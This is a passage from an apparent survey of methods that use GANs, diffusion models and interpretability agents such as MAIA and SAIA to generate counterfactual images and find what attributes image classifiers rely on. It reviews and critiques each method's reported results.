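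These changes all occur together, so the direction can't show which of them MemNet responds to. It might respond only to size, and the brighter colours might be a side effect of how BigGAN arranges its latent space. To examine size separately, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained a second direction, replacing MemNet with a program that measures object size. They tested both directions on people, who watched a stream of images and pressed a key whenever one repeated.

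Moving from α = −0.2 to α = 0.2 along the MemNet direction multiplied the odds of recognising a repeat by about 2.2, based on the fitted coefficient of 1.92. Moving along the size direction, over a range chosen by eye to produce similar changes in size, multiplied the odds by only about 1.2. Size therefore seems to explain a small part of what people remember. A tester could find out how much MemNet relies on size by running the same comparison on its score. The memory test instead shows that MemNet's scores partly match what people remember.

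People were equally good at telling the generated images from photographs at every value of α, so the direction's effect did not come from making the images look odd.

### Exaggerating a class step by step

That method could only alter images that BigGAN had generated. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) starts from any image. An encoder turns the image into a code, and a generator receives this code along with the output that the classifier should give for the new version. This target output is the number of a bin, one of several equal intervals between probabilities 0 and 1. With ten bins, a tester can take a face with a smile probability of 0.25 and ask for a version in each of the other nine, which gives a series from "not smiling" to "smiling".

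Let I(x, δ) be the altered image when the tester asks for a change of δ in the classifier's output f. Training includes a loss for each of three requirements. A discriminator checks that the images look real. The classifier has to respond as requested:

f(I(x, δ)) ≈ f(x) + δ

And the changes have to be reversible:

I(x, 0) = x and I(I(x, δ), −δ) = x

The last requirement discourages the generator from replacing the person with somebody else who happens to be smiling.

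Singla and colleagues tested the method on a shortcut they had planted. They trained one smile classifier on CelebA photographs in which every smiling face was male, and another on photographs balanced by gender. A separate gender classifier compared each altered face with the original. When the method removed smiles, the apparent gender changed in 35% of the faces for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added smiles, the figures were 12% and 7%. The search therefore exposed the shortcut, much more clearly when smiles were removed, although somebody had to suspect gender to count the changes. The balanced classifier's figures roughly indicate how often gender changes as a side effect.

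Singla and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and measured the hearts in the altered images. Hearts grew when the requested output went up and shrank when it went down, which is better evidence than an expert's impression that the images look right. The shrunken hearts did not differ significantly in size from healthy ones in real scans. Singla and colleagues conclude that the enlarged hearts did not differ from those of real patients either, but the reported p-value is below 0.01, which would normally count as a difference.

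A generator that receives the classifier's output during training can also change features that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a classifier detects smiles from the mouth alone, but smiling people in the photographs wear more makeup. The images in the top bin of classifier outputs then contain more makeup, and the discriminator's feedback pushes the generator to match everything typical of that bin. The generator will add lipstick and eyeshadow along with the smile, and a tester who sees the result may conclude that the classifier relies on makeup. The balanced classifier that Singla and colleagues trained is a useful control for this problem only if both generators learned from photographs with the same mix of men and women.

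### Dividing factors into causal and non-causal

One answer to the makeup problem is to give the generator separate controls for what affects the classifier and what doesn't. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the latent vector into causal factors u, which should affect the classifier's answer Y, and other factors v, which the generator needs in order to produce realistic images. They train a generator g to maximise

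I(u; Y) + λ · D(p(g(u, v)), p(X))

The first term is the mutual information between the causal factors and the classifier's output. D increases as the distribution of the generated images gets closer to that of the real images X, and λ sets the weight of D.

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the answer that disappears once u is known:

I(u; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | u)]

If a classifier gives each of two answers half the time, the entropy of its answer, H(Y), is 1 bit. If knowing the factor u makes the answer 90% predictable, whatever the value of u, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so u carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. A factor that leaves both answers equally likely carries no information about the answer.

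Mutual information normally measures association, not causation. But the program draws u independently of v and then makes the image from both, so any association between u and the answer can only arise because u changed the image. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that under these conditions the mutual information equals information flow, a measure of causal influence.

The second term keeps the search among plausible images. Without it, u could produce combinations that never occur, which would not make a helpful explanation. The two terms can conflict. In one worked example, a classifier outputs yes only if two conditions both hold. When λ is small, both causal factors point in nearly the same direction, the one that changes the output most. A larger λ pushes them apart, because two different directions represent the data better.

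To decide how many factors to use, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start with only non-causal factors and add more until the fit stops improving. They then convert these to causal factors one at a time, raising λ at each step to keep the images realistic, and stop when the mutual information levels off. For a CNN that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this gave one causal factor and seven non-causal factors. Changing the causal factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3, while changing the others altered properties such as slant and thickness without affecting the CNN's answer.

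They also tested a CNN that sorts small greyscale pictures of clothes into T-shirts, dresses and coats, this time with two causal factors and four others. For each picture, they replaced one factor with a random value, generated a new picture and ran the classifier on it. Randomising a causal factor reduced accuracy considerably, while randomising any of the others had a negligible effect. Randomising a factor keeps the picture plausible, whereas an older test, which removes features by covering up pixels, produces pictures unlike anything the classifier learned from.

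The result is reassuring but not very surprising, since the training had pushed whatever affects the classifier into u. It also leaves open what each causal factor means. Rotating the two causal factors into each other would not change their joint mutual information with the classifier's answer, so that term does not separate, say, sleeve length from width. This is the problem that Locatello and colleagues identified, but limited to the factors that affect the classifier. The pictures were also only 28 pixels wide, very unlike the photographs that most CNNs receive.

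### Training a StyleGAN2 around the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which uses StyleGAN2's style coordinates to separate the attributes of realistic images. An ordinary StyleGAN2 may not learn to generate the features the classifier relies on, so StylEx trains a new one for each classifier.

An encoder E turns an image x into a vector w. The program appends the classifier's output C(x) to w, and linear transformations convert the combined vector into style coordinates. The generator uses these coordinates to produce a reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). The encoder, generator and discriminator train together, while the classifier stays fixed. Because the style coordinates now depend directly on the classifier's output, more of them should control features that affect that output.

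The training minimises a sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv, the loss from the discriminator, and L_reg, the penalty on uneven steps in w, are standard parts of StyleGAN2's training. The reconstruction loss is

L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

The first part of the reconstruction loss adds up the pixel differences between the original image and its reconstruction. Another part, LPIPS, compares features that a CNN computes from the two images, which matches human judgments of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The last part penalizes differences between the codes the encoder gives the two images.

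The classifier loss is

L_cls = D_KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

which is zero if the classifier gives both images the same probabilities. Suppose it rates a leaf as 90% likely to be sick. A reconstruction rated at 50% costs 0.51, and one rated at 10% costs 1.76. Without this term, a generator could smooth away the small brown spots that make a leaf look diseased and pay very little for it, because they cover so few pixels.

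### The AttFind search

Once the generator is trained, a program called AttFind searches for the style coordinates that affect the classifier. To find what makes the classifier label images as dogs, it starts with images that the classifier does not label as dogs. For each image, it shifts each style coordinate up and then down, generates the resulting image, and records how much the logit for "dog" changes. It averages these changes over the images and picks the coordinate and direction with the largest average.

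AttFind ignores any coordinate for which a shift in either direction raises the average logit. Such a coordinate probably has no consistent meaning for the classifier and may only distort the image.

After choosing a coordinate, AttFind removes every image whose logit it raised by more than a set threshold. It then repeats the selection on the remaining images until it has enough coordinates or runs out of images. Removal matters because the most effective coordinates may all work on the same images. Suppose there are 100 images and the threshold is 1. Coordinate A raises the logit by 3 on the first 50 images, B raises it by 2 on the same 50, and C raises it by 1.5 on the other 50. None has any effect elsewhere, so the averages are 1.5, 1 and 0.75. Choosing the two coordinates with the highest averages would select A and B and leave half the images unexplained. AttFind picks A, removes the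 first 50 images and then picks C.

One way to explain a classifier's output for a single image is independent selection, which tries each coordinate that AttFind found and shows those with the largest effects on that image. For one face classified as old, the five coordinates selected this way differed from those with the largest average effect over all faces.

Subset selection looks for a set of attributes that together change the classifier's prediction. It applies the most effective attribute first, then keeps adding whichever has the largest further effect until the prediction changes. Ten attributes have 1,024 possible combinations, but this procedure needs at most 55 trials (10 + 9 + … + 1). In one example, three changes to a sick leaf each had a small effect on the output, but together they made the classifier label it healthy. Because the procedure adds attributes one at a time,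 it can miss two that only work as a pair.

### What people saw and how often the answer changed

*Explaining in Style* reports tests on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. The attributes that AttFind ranked highest were often easy to name. For cats and dogs, they included eye shape, an open mouth, and pointed or floppy ears. For leaves and retinas, they matched known signs of disease.

In a user study, people saw two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The researchers also changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped. For comparison, they ran AttFind on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

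| Classifier | Correct choices, StylEx | Correct choices, Wu and colleagues' coordinates | Answers flipped, StylEx | Answers flipped, ordinary StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 | 0.783 | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 0.983 | 0.85 | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.933 | 0.65 | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Wild cat species | not tested | not tested | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 0.916 | 0.91 | 91.2% | 58.2% |
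| Retinas | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

The last two columns show when the extra training is worthwhile. The training made almost no difference for faces, so someone testing a face classifier could run AttFind on an existing StyleGAN2 and avoid a great deal of computing. It was essential for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy ones. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to flip the classification, and it took 40 to flip it for 94% of the images.

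Changing the coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' method flipped at most 16.9% of any classifier's predictions. The comparison is weak because they designed the method to find coordinates for attributes that a person has already named. But it does show that the coordinates most closely tied to a label are often not the ones that change the classifier's predictions.

People also used one to four words to describe what they saw change. For faces and for cats and dogs, all but one of the StylEx coordinates had a word that everybody used, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. Fewer than half of the coordinates chosen by the other method had such a word.

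These answers are some protection against adversarial changes, since people can't describe a pattern they can't see. But in principle, a coordinate could draw a pair of glasses and also add a faint pattern, and the classifier might be responding to the pattern. This could happen because the classifier loss rewards the generator for any detail, visible or not, that brings the classifier's output closer to the original value. The reconstruction loss and the discriminator discourage such patterns but don't rule them out. The perfect score for retinas is the hardest to judge because no user study supports it, only the resemblance to known signs of disease.

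A tester can check whether a classifier relies on a suspected attribute by varying that attribute in another way. If the age classifier responds to glasses, its output should also differ between two photographs of the same person, one with glasses and one without.

### When a flipped answer is an attack

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes searching a generative model's attributes for changes that make a gender classifier give the wrong answer. People could see that the face had changed, but the image still looked like an ordinary photograph.

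This is very close to what StylEx does. If adding glasses changes a classifier's answer from "woman" to "man", a security researcher would call the image an attack, because the person looks as much like a woman as before. A tester can also use the image as an explanation, since it shows that the classifier relies on glasses.

The search gives no information about the true label. *Explaining in Style* warns that a changed output may reflect a bias in the classifier rather than a real connection between the attribute and the label. Suppose somebody photographed all the sick leaves on a grey table and all the healthy ones on a white table. A search might find that a whiter table makes the classifier answer "healthy". This would describe the classifier correctly but would not help a gardener. The risk of misreading such a result is greatest in medicine, where a doctor who sees a convincing picture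 of a retina "becoming healthy" may take it for information about the disease.

Testers use the search to expose shortcuts like the table, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether each attribute should affect the classifier's output.

### Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

Comparing several large networks with StylEx takes a lot of computation, because a new StyleGAN2 has to be trained for each one. It is also unclear whether StylEx would work on all of ImageNet, where a change that matters for a snake is meaningless for a church. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used a single diffusion model to explain many ImageNet classifiers.

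Their method, DVCE, adds noise to a photograph for half of a 200-step schedule, so that the broad layout survives, and then removes it again. At every step back, the program estimates what the finished picture would look like and runs the classifier on that estimate, since ordinary classifiers can't cope with heavy noise. It then nudges the picture in the direction

g = 0.1 · g_class − 0.15 · g_dist

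Here g_class is the direction that most increases the log probability of the target class, and g_dist is the direction that most increases the pixel distance from the original photograph. The program scales both to length 1 so that the same two settings work across images and classifiers. The first term makes the classifier more likely to assign the picture to the target class, and the second moves the picture back towards the photograph.

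The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet without class labels, so it never learned to link the label "cheetah" to a particular appearance. This addresses the concern that a generator might exaggerate the features of the class it is given. Augustin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for this reason, saying that its class-conditional GAN might introduce a bias.

The first version of the method failed on ordinary classifiers. When it edited a picture of a ladybird so that one such network would classify it as a weevil, the probability of "weevil" reached 0.99 although the picture had hardly changed. The search had found an adversarial example despite the diffusion model.

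To fix this, Augustin and colleagues added a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Such "robust" classifiers are less accurate, but following their gradients produces visible features of the target class. If the robust classifier's gradient lies more than 30 degrees from the tested classifier's, the program moves it to exactly 30 degrees. The resulting direction still raises the tested classifier's output. With this change, the ladybird in the image visibly changed into a weevil.

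This repair brings back some of the problem that the unlabelled diffusion model had solved. At 30 degrees, the direction combines 0.87 parts of the tested classifier's gradient with 0.5 parts that come only from the robust classifier. The tested classifier's gradient barely changes the picture when used alone, so much of what a person sees may come from the robust classifier, and a tester might attribute a feature to the wrong network. The tested classifier does have some influence, since three ordinary networks explained with the same robust classifier gave somewhat different pictures. For example, the roofs and towers changed differently when buildings became churches or stupas.

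### Validity, closeness and realism

Augustin and colleagues judge a counterfactual image by three criteria. It is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability, close if it differs little from the original, and realistic if it resembles a natural photograph. They measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. FID has the same formula as the segmentation distance that Bau and colleagues used, but compares CNN features instead of object counts.

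A method that changes nothing gets a good FID, because the original photographs are real. The researchers therefore divided the classes into two sets and scored only images that had moved from one set to the other. Twenty people also judged whether the changes were meaningful and subtle, and whether the image looked realistic. The table compares DVCE with a direct search over pixels and with Blended Diffusion, an image editor that the researchers adapted for the task.

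| Measure | DVCE | Pixel search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Pixel distance from original | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| People found the change meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| People found the change subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| People found the image realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |

DVCE had the best FID and the most meaningful changes, while the pixel search stayed closer to the original. Blended Diffusion had the worst FID, which is a measure of realism, but people found its images the most realistic. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class, so an attractive photograph of a wolf would count as realistic even if it had nothing in common with the dingo in the original. Still, people accepted only about a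 third of DVCE's images as realistic, which is low for a method whose main advantage is supposed to be realism.

None of the measures directly tests whether the visible change caused the change in the classifier's output. An adversarial example would score very well on validity and closeness, and its failure would be apparent only from the FID and people's responses.

The measurements of validity, closeness and FID also come from a robust classifier, because the pixel search works only on robust classifiers. DVCE did not need the 30-degree correction for that classifier. For ordinary classifiers, which most people use, the main comparison provides only example pictures as evidence. These results date from 2022. A better diffusion model would probably make the images more realistic, but it would not show which of the two classifiers a feature came from. A tester could check this by repeating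 the search with a different robust classifier and keeping only the features that appear both times.

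## Testing object and scene classifiers

In these searches, the classifier's output determines what changes in the picture. A tester who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background has to change the background deliberately, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with hair length. This is harder for objects than for faces. Aligned faces have the same parts in the same places, so one latent direction can lengthen the hair on almost any of them, whereas a snake and a church have no parts in common. Objects also appear at any size and angle, often half hidden, and a scene such as a kitchen contains dozens of them.

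Testers also don't agree on a short list of factors for objects and scenes. For a face, most would start with age, hair, skin and expression, but the list for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet might include the weather, the camera angle, the material of a chair or the breed of a dog.

### Separate controls for shape, texture and background

One solution is to use only factors that every picture of a single object has. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, chose the object's shape, its texture and the background, and trained a separate generator for each. Every generator receives a noise vector and a class label. The shape generator produces a mask m, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere. The texture generator fills a whole frame f with the object's surface, and the background generator produces a scene b without the object. A fixed formula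 then combines them:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. During training, all three generators receive the same noise and label, and the combined image has to match the picture that BigGAN makes from them. Afterwards, the tester can give each generator a different label and get, for example, a triumphal arch with elephant skin in front of a viaduct. With 1,000 classes there are a billion such combinations.

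If the generators were trained only to match BigGAN's picture, the mask could be 1 everywhere and the texture generator could draw the whole image. Sauer and Geiger therefore penalised masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the image. They also penalised textures that differed from a grid of small patches cut from the object, and backgrounds in which an object-finding network still detected something. When they dropped the texture penalty, the mask grew to cover about 90% of the image.

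They used the images mainly to train classifiers, and used test images from other sources to measure what those classifiers relied on. In one simple case, the texture of a handwritten digit and the texture of its background each indicated which digit it was. An ordinary network scored 100% on such digits but 10.1% when the textures were random, no better than guessing, so it had learned nothing useful about shape. Adding counterfactual images to its training raised the latter score to 85.7%.

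For ImageNet, they gave a ResNet-50 three outputs and trained one to name the class of the shape, one the class of the texture and one the class of the background. They then tested the outputs on the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as the cat with elephant skin. An ordinary ResNet-50 relied on shape in 21.4% of its decisions, compared with 54.8% for the shape output and 16.7% for the texture output.

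To measure reliance on the background, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto a background from their own class with accuracy on the same objects on random backgrounds. The gap was 7.3 points (86.2 − 78.9) for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.3 points (83.4 − 80.1) after training on the counterfactual images. This training more than halved the gap, but it also lowered accuracy on objects with backgrounds from their own class by 2.8 points.

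The shape figures have the same problem that Burgert and colleagues pointed out, because the texture in those test images also fills the background. The three generators could separate texture from background. A tester could give their images to any trained classifier and count how often its answer matches the label used for the shape, the texture or the background. The separation isn't perfect, though. For a small object, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture still contains a lot of sky, so an answer that matches the texture label may be a response to the sky. Parts of the original object, such as a dog's snout, also sometimes remain in the background. Sauer and Geiger consider this harmless because another object will cover them, but a small object might not.

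The method also needs one main object in front of a clear background, which rules out busy scenes and most medical images. According to *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022), the method doesn't generalise to cases where the number of factors is unknown, and that training a generator for each aspect of an image is infeasible. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, adds that the method is computationally demanding. This seems overstated, since Sauer and Geiger started from an already trained BigGAN and needed only 12 hours on one graphics card. The fixed list of factors is a more serious limit, because these generators can't be used to test whether snow or a passer-by affects the classifier's answer.

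### Describing the change in words

With a text-to-image diffusion model, the tester can specify snow in the prompt. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole test, starting from labelled photographs. A captioning model first describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photograph might become a sculpture). If the caption describes a hockey puck on a wooden table, the language model might make the table marble or add a thunderstorm. Prabhu and colleagues trained the language model on about 600 sample edits written by GPT-3.5.

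A filter removes edits that affect the labelled object, because a change such as "dog" to "cat" would make the label wrong. It also removes edits that hardly change the meaning.

Next, Stable Diffusion has to redraw the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping everything else. The program first inverts the photograph by running the denoising steps backwards, and records the compressed image zₖ at each step k. Running forwards again under the guidance of a caption tends to drift away from this path. Text-guided diffusion combines a prediction made with the caption and one made with an empty caption, so the program adjusts the numbers that stand for the empty caption, ∅ₖ, to minimise

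‖zₖ₋₁ − S(ẑₖ, ∅ₖ, c)‖²

Here c is the original caption, ẑₖ is the compressed image reached so far, and S is one denoising step. Once the path reproduces the photograph, the program swaps in the new caption. To preserve the layout, it reuses the original's attention maps, which link words and regions of the picture to one another, for part of the process.

How long to reuse these maps depends on the edit, since a change of weather needs more freedom than a change of colour. The program tries several settings and scores the results with CLIP. Let ΔI be the change in CLIP's features for the image, and ΔT the change in its features for the caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

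cos = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

A high value means the image changed in the same way as the caption. (Prabhu and colleagues write the score as one minus this cosine but keep the images that score high, which is presumably a slip.) The program also rejects any image that CLIP scores as closer to the old caption than to the new one.

Finally, the program runs the classifier under test on the photograph and the edited image and records the change in accuracy and in the probability of the correct class. Prabhu and colleagues used photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which networks are known to rely on context, and obtained 781 edited images. The table gives the share of correct answers. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them instead of sliding filters over the image. ConvNeXt is a more recent CNN than ResNet-50.

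| Images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructions without an edit | 79.9% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 55.9% |
| A random word of the caption changed | 78.8% | 85.8% | 81.9% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions show that passing a photograph through Stable Diffusion doesn't hurt accuracy by itself. Editing still might, because LANCE's edited images are much further from real photographs (an FID of 55, against 14 for the reconstructions). But the images with a random word changed have an FID of 52 and mostly caused smaller drops than LANCE's edits, so poor image quality probably isn't the main reason for the drops LANCE causes. LANCE's advantage over random changes is not very robust, however. When an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five,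 random changes lowered accuracy more than LANCE's edits did for ResNet-50 (3.6 points against 2.9) and for CLIP (3.5 against 2.6).

Changing the background shifted the probabilities more than the other four kinds of edit did. The results for single classes are probably more useful to an engineer than the averages. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and found that ResNet-50's score for "dog sled" depends heavily on the breed of the dogs. The model no longer recognised the sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies, perhaps because ImageNet has few images of schnauzers pulling sleds.

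### Edits that change too much or spoil the label

LANCE's edits had side effects, as text-driven edits of faces do. When an edited caption changed a woman to a lifeguard, the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. When the caption changed "people" to "athletes", the generator changed their apparent race. The CLIP score won't reliably detect such changes, since CLIP may also associate lifeguards with muscles.

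Prabhu and colleagues had 15 people rate 50 edited images on a scale from 1 to 5. The edits averaged 4.5 for making only relevant changes and 3.7 for making the requested change. Background edits scored lowest on making the requested change, with 3.3, because they sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. A tester can also check automatically whether a background edit changed the object, by cutting out the object before and after the edit and comparing the two.

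An edit can also make the original label false. For the class "space bar", LANCE replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar, so a network should stop predicting "space bar" for the edited image. The caption filter removed most edits of this kind but missed a change from "typewriter" to "painting". The raters found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images.

The other 5% matter because the measured drops are small. ResNet-50 would normally get about 80% of those images right. If it got all of them wrong because the object had gone, that would account for 0.05 × 80 = 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. For ConvNeXt, the same calculation gives 4.3 points, slightly more than its whole drop. This is the worst case, and 50 images give only a rough estimate, but researchers should check the label on every image before interpreting a drop of this size.

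### A test set made of failures

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images from short descriptions such as "a backpack in the wheat field", without a starting photograph. They combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A version of CLIP recognised the objects in about 94% of these images, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. To make the test harder, they kept only images that four networks all misclassified. People then removed those in which the object was missing or unrecognisable, which left 4,835 images.

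| Network | ImageNet photographs | New background | New texture | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (CNN) | 62.8% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 67.7% | 12.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 72.1% | 10.5% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 68.7% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 62.5% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 20.6% | 22.9% | 29.3% |

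These drops of up to 60 points are a poor measure of how much an unusual background harms a network, because selecting images that networks misclassify would lower the scores on any kind of image. When Zhang and colleagues made the same selection from ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP with ViT-B/16 recognised only 11.1% of them, compared with 21.9% of ImageNet-D as a whole. The result does show that networks share many of their failures, since a fifth network usually misclassifies an image that four others have misclassified.

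The selection also complicates the comparison between CNNs and transformers. The plain transformers did slightly worse than the CNNs on backgrounds and slightly better on textures and materials. But one of the four networks used to select the images was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and none was a transformer trained in the same way. Images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong are probably harder for other CNNs than for transformers. This could explain the transformers' lead on textures and materials, but not the CNNs' small lead on backgrounds.

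Zhang and colleagues also asked LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely. LLaVA chose correctly 49.7% of the time and MiniGPT-4 72.0%. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with the much lower ones in the table.

Training on generated images that the four networks had classified correctly raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and places, its accuracy rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. Extra training on ordinary ImageNet photographs had brought it to 24.8%, so the generated images added only 1.3 points. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D may therefore come from adapting to Stable Diffusion's style.

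### Image properties behind AlexNet's match with the brain

Testers can also use diffusion models to investigate which image properties make a network's responses resemble the brain's. AlexNet's responses to photographs, for example, partly predict activity in people's visual cortex. Rong, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling core, interpretable image properties underlying model-brain similarity with generative models*, made variations of images that kept some information, such as the edges, the background or the content of the caption, and let the rest change. They then measured how similar AlexNet's representation was to brain scans, treating the two as similar if pairs of images that produced very different responses in one also did so in the other.

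The match with a higher region, the occipital temporal cortex, stayed stable as long as the variations kept the picture's meaning, even when the layout changed a lot, but the match with early visual cortex did not. This suggests that AlexNet resembles the higher region because both respond to what a picture shows rather than to where its edges lie. Rong and colleagues published the finding as a conference abstract without figures, so readers can't tell from it how much the match varied. The finding also concerns AlexNet's internal responses, and AlexNet might still use other properties to choose a class.

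### Agents that plan their own tests

LANCE makes the same kinds of edit whatever the network does, whereas an agent can choose its next test based on the last result. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, in which the model GPT-4V writes and runs small programs to study another network. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most, generate images from descriptions, edit images, and measure the unit's response to each. If a unit responds to a bow tie on a dog, MAIA might generate a bow tie on a child to test whether the dog matters. It revises its hypothesis after each experiment and ends with a written description of the unit. To reduce confirmation bias, it can ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypothesis, to describe the images.

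Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to describe 100 units in each of three networks, two CNNs and a vision transformer. To test each description, a language model turned it into prompts for images that should activate the unit and images that should not. By this test, MAIA's descriptions were better in all three networks than those of MILAN, an older system that uses only the photographs that most activate a unit, and often as good as those of human experts. But the test mainly ranks descriptions against one another, so one will rank first even if they all miss what the unit responds to.

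Rott Shaham and colleagues made a stricter test possible by building 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions are known. They built the units from a program that finds whatever object a text names. Some units respond to one thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. MAIA again described the units better than MILAN and about as well as people. However, these units can only represent simple concepts that the program is able to find. MAIA still needed human supervision, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its hypotheses and to draw conclusions from a few images.

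*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) addressed this weakness with SAIA, a successor that studies whole classifiers. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as that the classifier gives teddy bears higher scores in classrooms, a separate language model writes ten prompts that should produce high scores and ten that should produce low ones. If the scores don't differ enough, SAIA receives the results and starts again. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

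To evaluate SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers, each with a planted dependence. For instance, one detects birds but lowers its score unless the bird is on a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the scores better than MAIA's did, and better than the best of ten MAIA runs. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth. For strong dependences, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to each alternative about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

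Combinations of attributes were harder to find. Of five classifiers that required two attributes together, SAIA found both attributes in four. Of five that accepted either attribute, it found both in only one, probably because it stopped once it had found one that worked. MAIA did not find both attributes for any classifier in either group.

*AnyBottle* (2026) applies MAIA to single visual concepts inside a network, with shortened instructions for smaller models and a limit of 25 rounds. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach to neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, running the experiments on a "digital twin", a model that predicts a neuron's response to any image.

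### Biases shared by the generator and the classifier

Stable Diffusion and many classifiers learned from photographs with similar correlations, which can hide the dependence a tester is looking for. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. If a tie detector gives high scores only when a man wears the tie, almost every test image will get a high score, and the results won't show that the detector depends on gender.

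They tested this by replacing "a person" in SAIA's prompts with either "a man" or "a woman", varying the share of "a man" from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the dependence on men every time, but needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men. In a separate test, they replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, which produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the fault or worked around it in 80% of these cases. If neutral prompts produce almost only men in a labelled sample of images, the prompts should mention women explicitly.

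The language model's biases can affect the hypotheses it proposes. SAIA did worse on classifiers with unusual dependences, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores when women wear the ties, than on those that matched common stereotypes.

Real photographs provide a check that doesn't depend on the generator. Li and colleagues used SAIA on the transformer version of CLIP and on YOLOv8, a convolutional network that detects objects for self-driving cars. They then chose real photographs with and without each attribute SAIA had found. The table gives the average scores for both groups.

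| Network and object | Attribute | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

All the differences are in the same direction in photographs as in generated images, which is good evidence that SAIA's findings are not just quirks of the generator. The differences are smaller in photographs for CLIP but larger for YOLOv8. This doesn't show that YOLOv8, the convolutional network, relies more on context than CLIP, the transformer, because their scores are on different scales and they perform different tasks.

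The photographs also differ in ways other than the attribute. Pedestrians away from a crossing may be smaller, further from the camera or partly hidden by parked cars, and any of these could lower YOLOv8's score. Painting the crossing out of the same photographs without changing the pedestrians would show how much of the difference in score is due to the crossing.

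## Generating images for single units and for disagreeing networks

MAIA, the agent that studies single units, can only try images that GPT-4V proposes, so it may miss a pattern that is hard to put into words. An older method, activation maximisation, needs no verbal description. It changes an arbitrary starting image step by step to raise a chosen unit's response. The final image should show what the unit detects.

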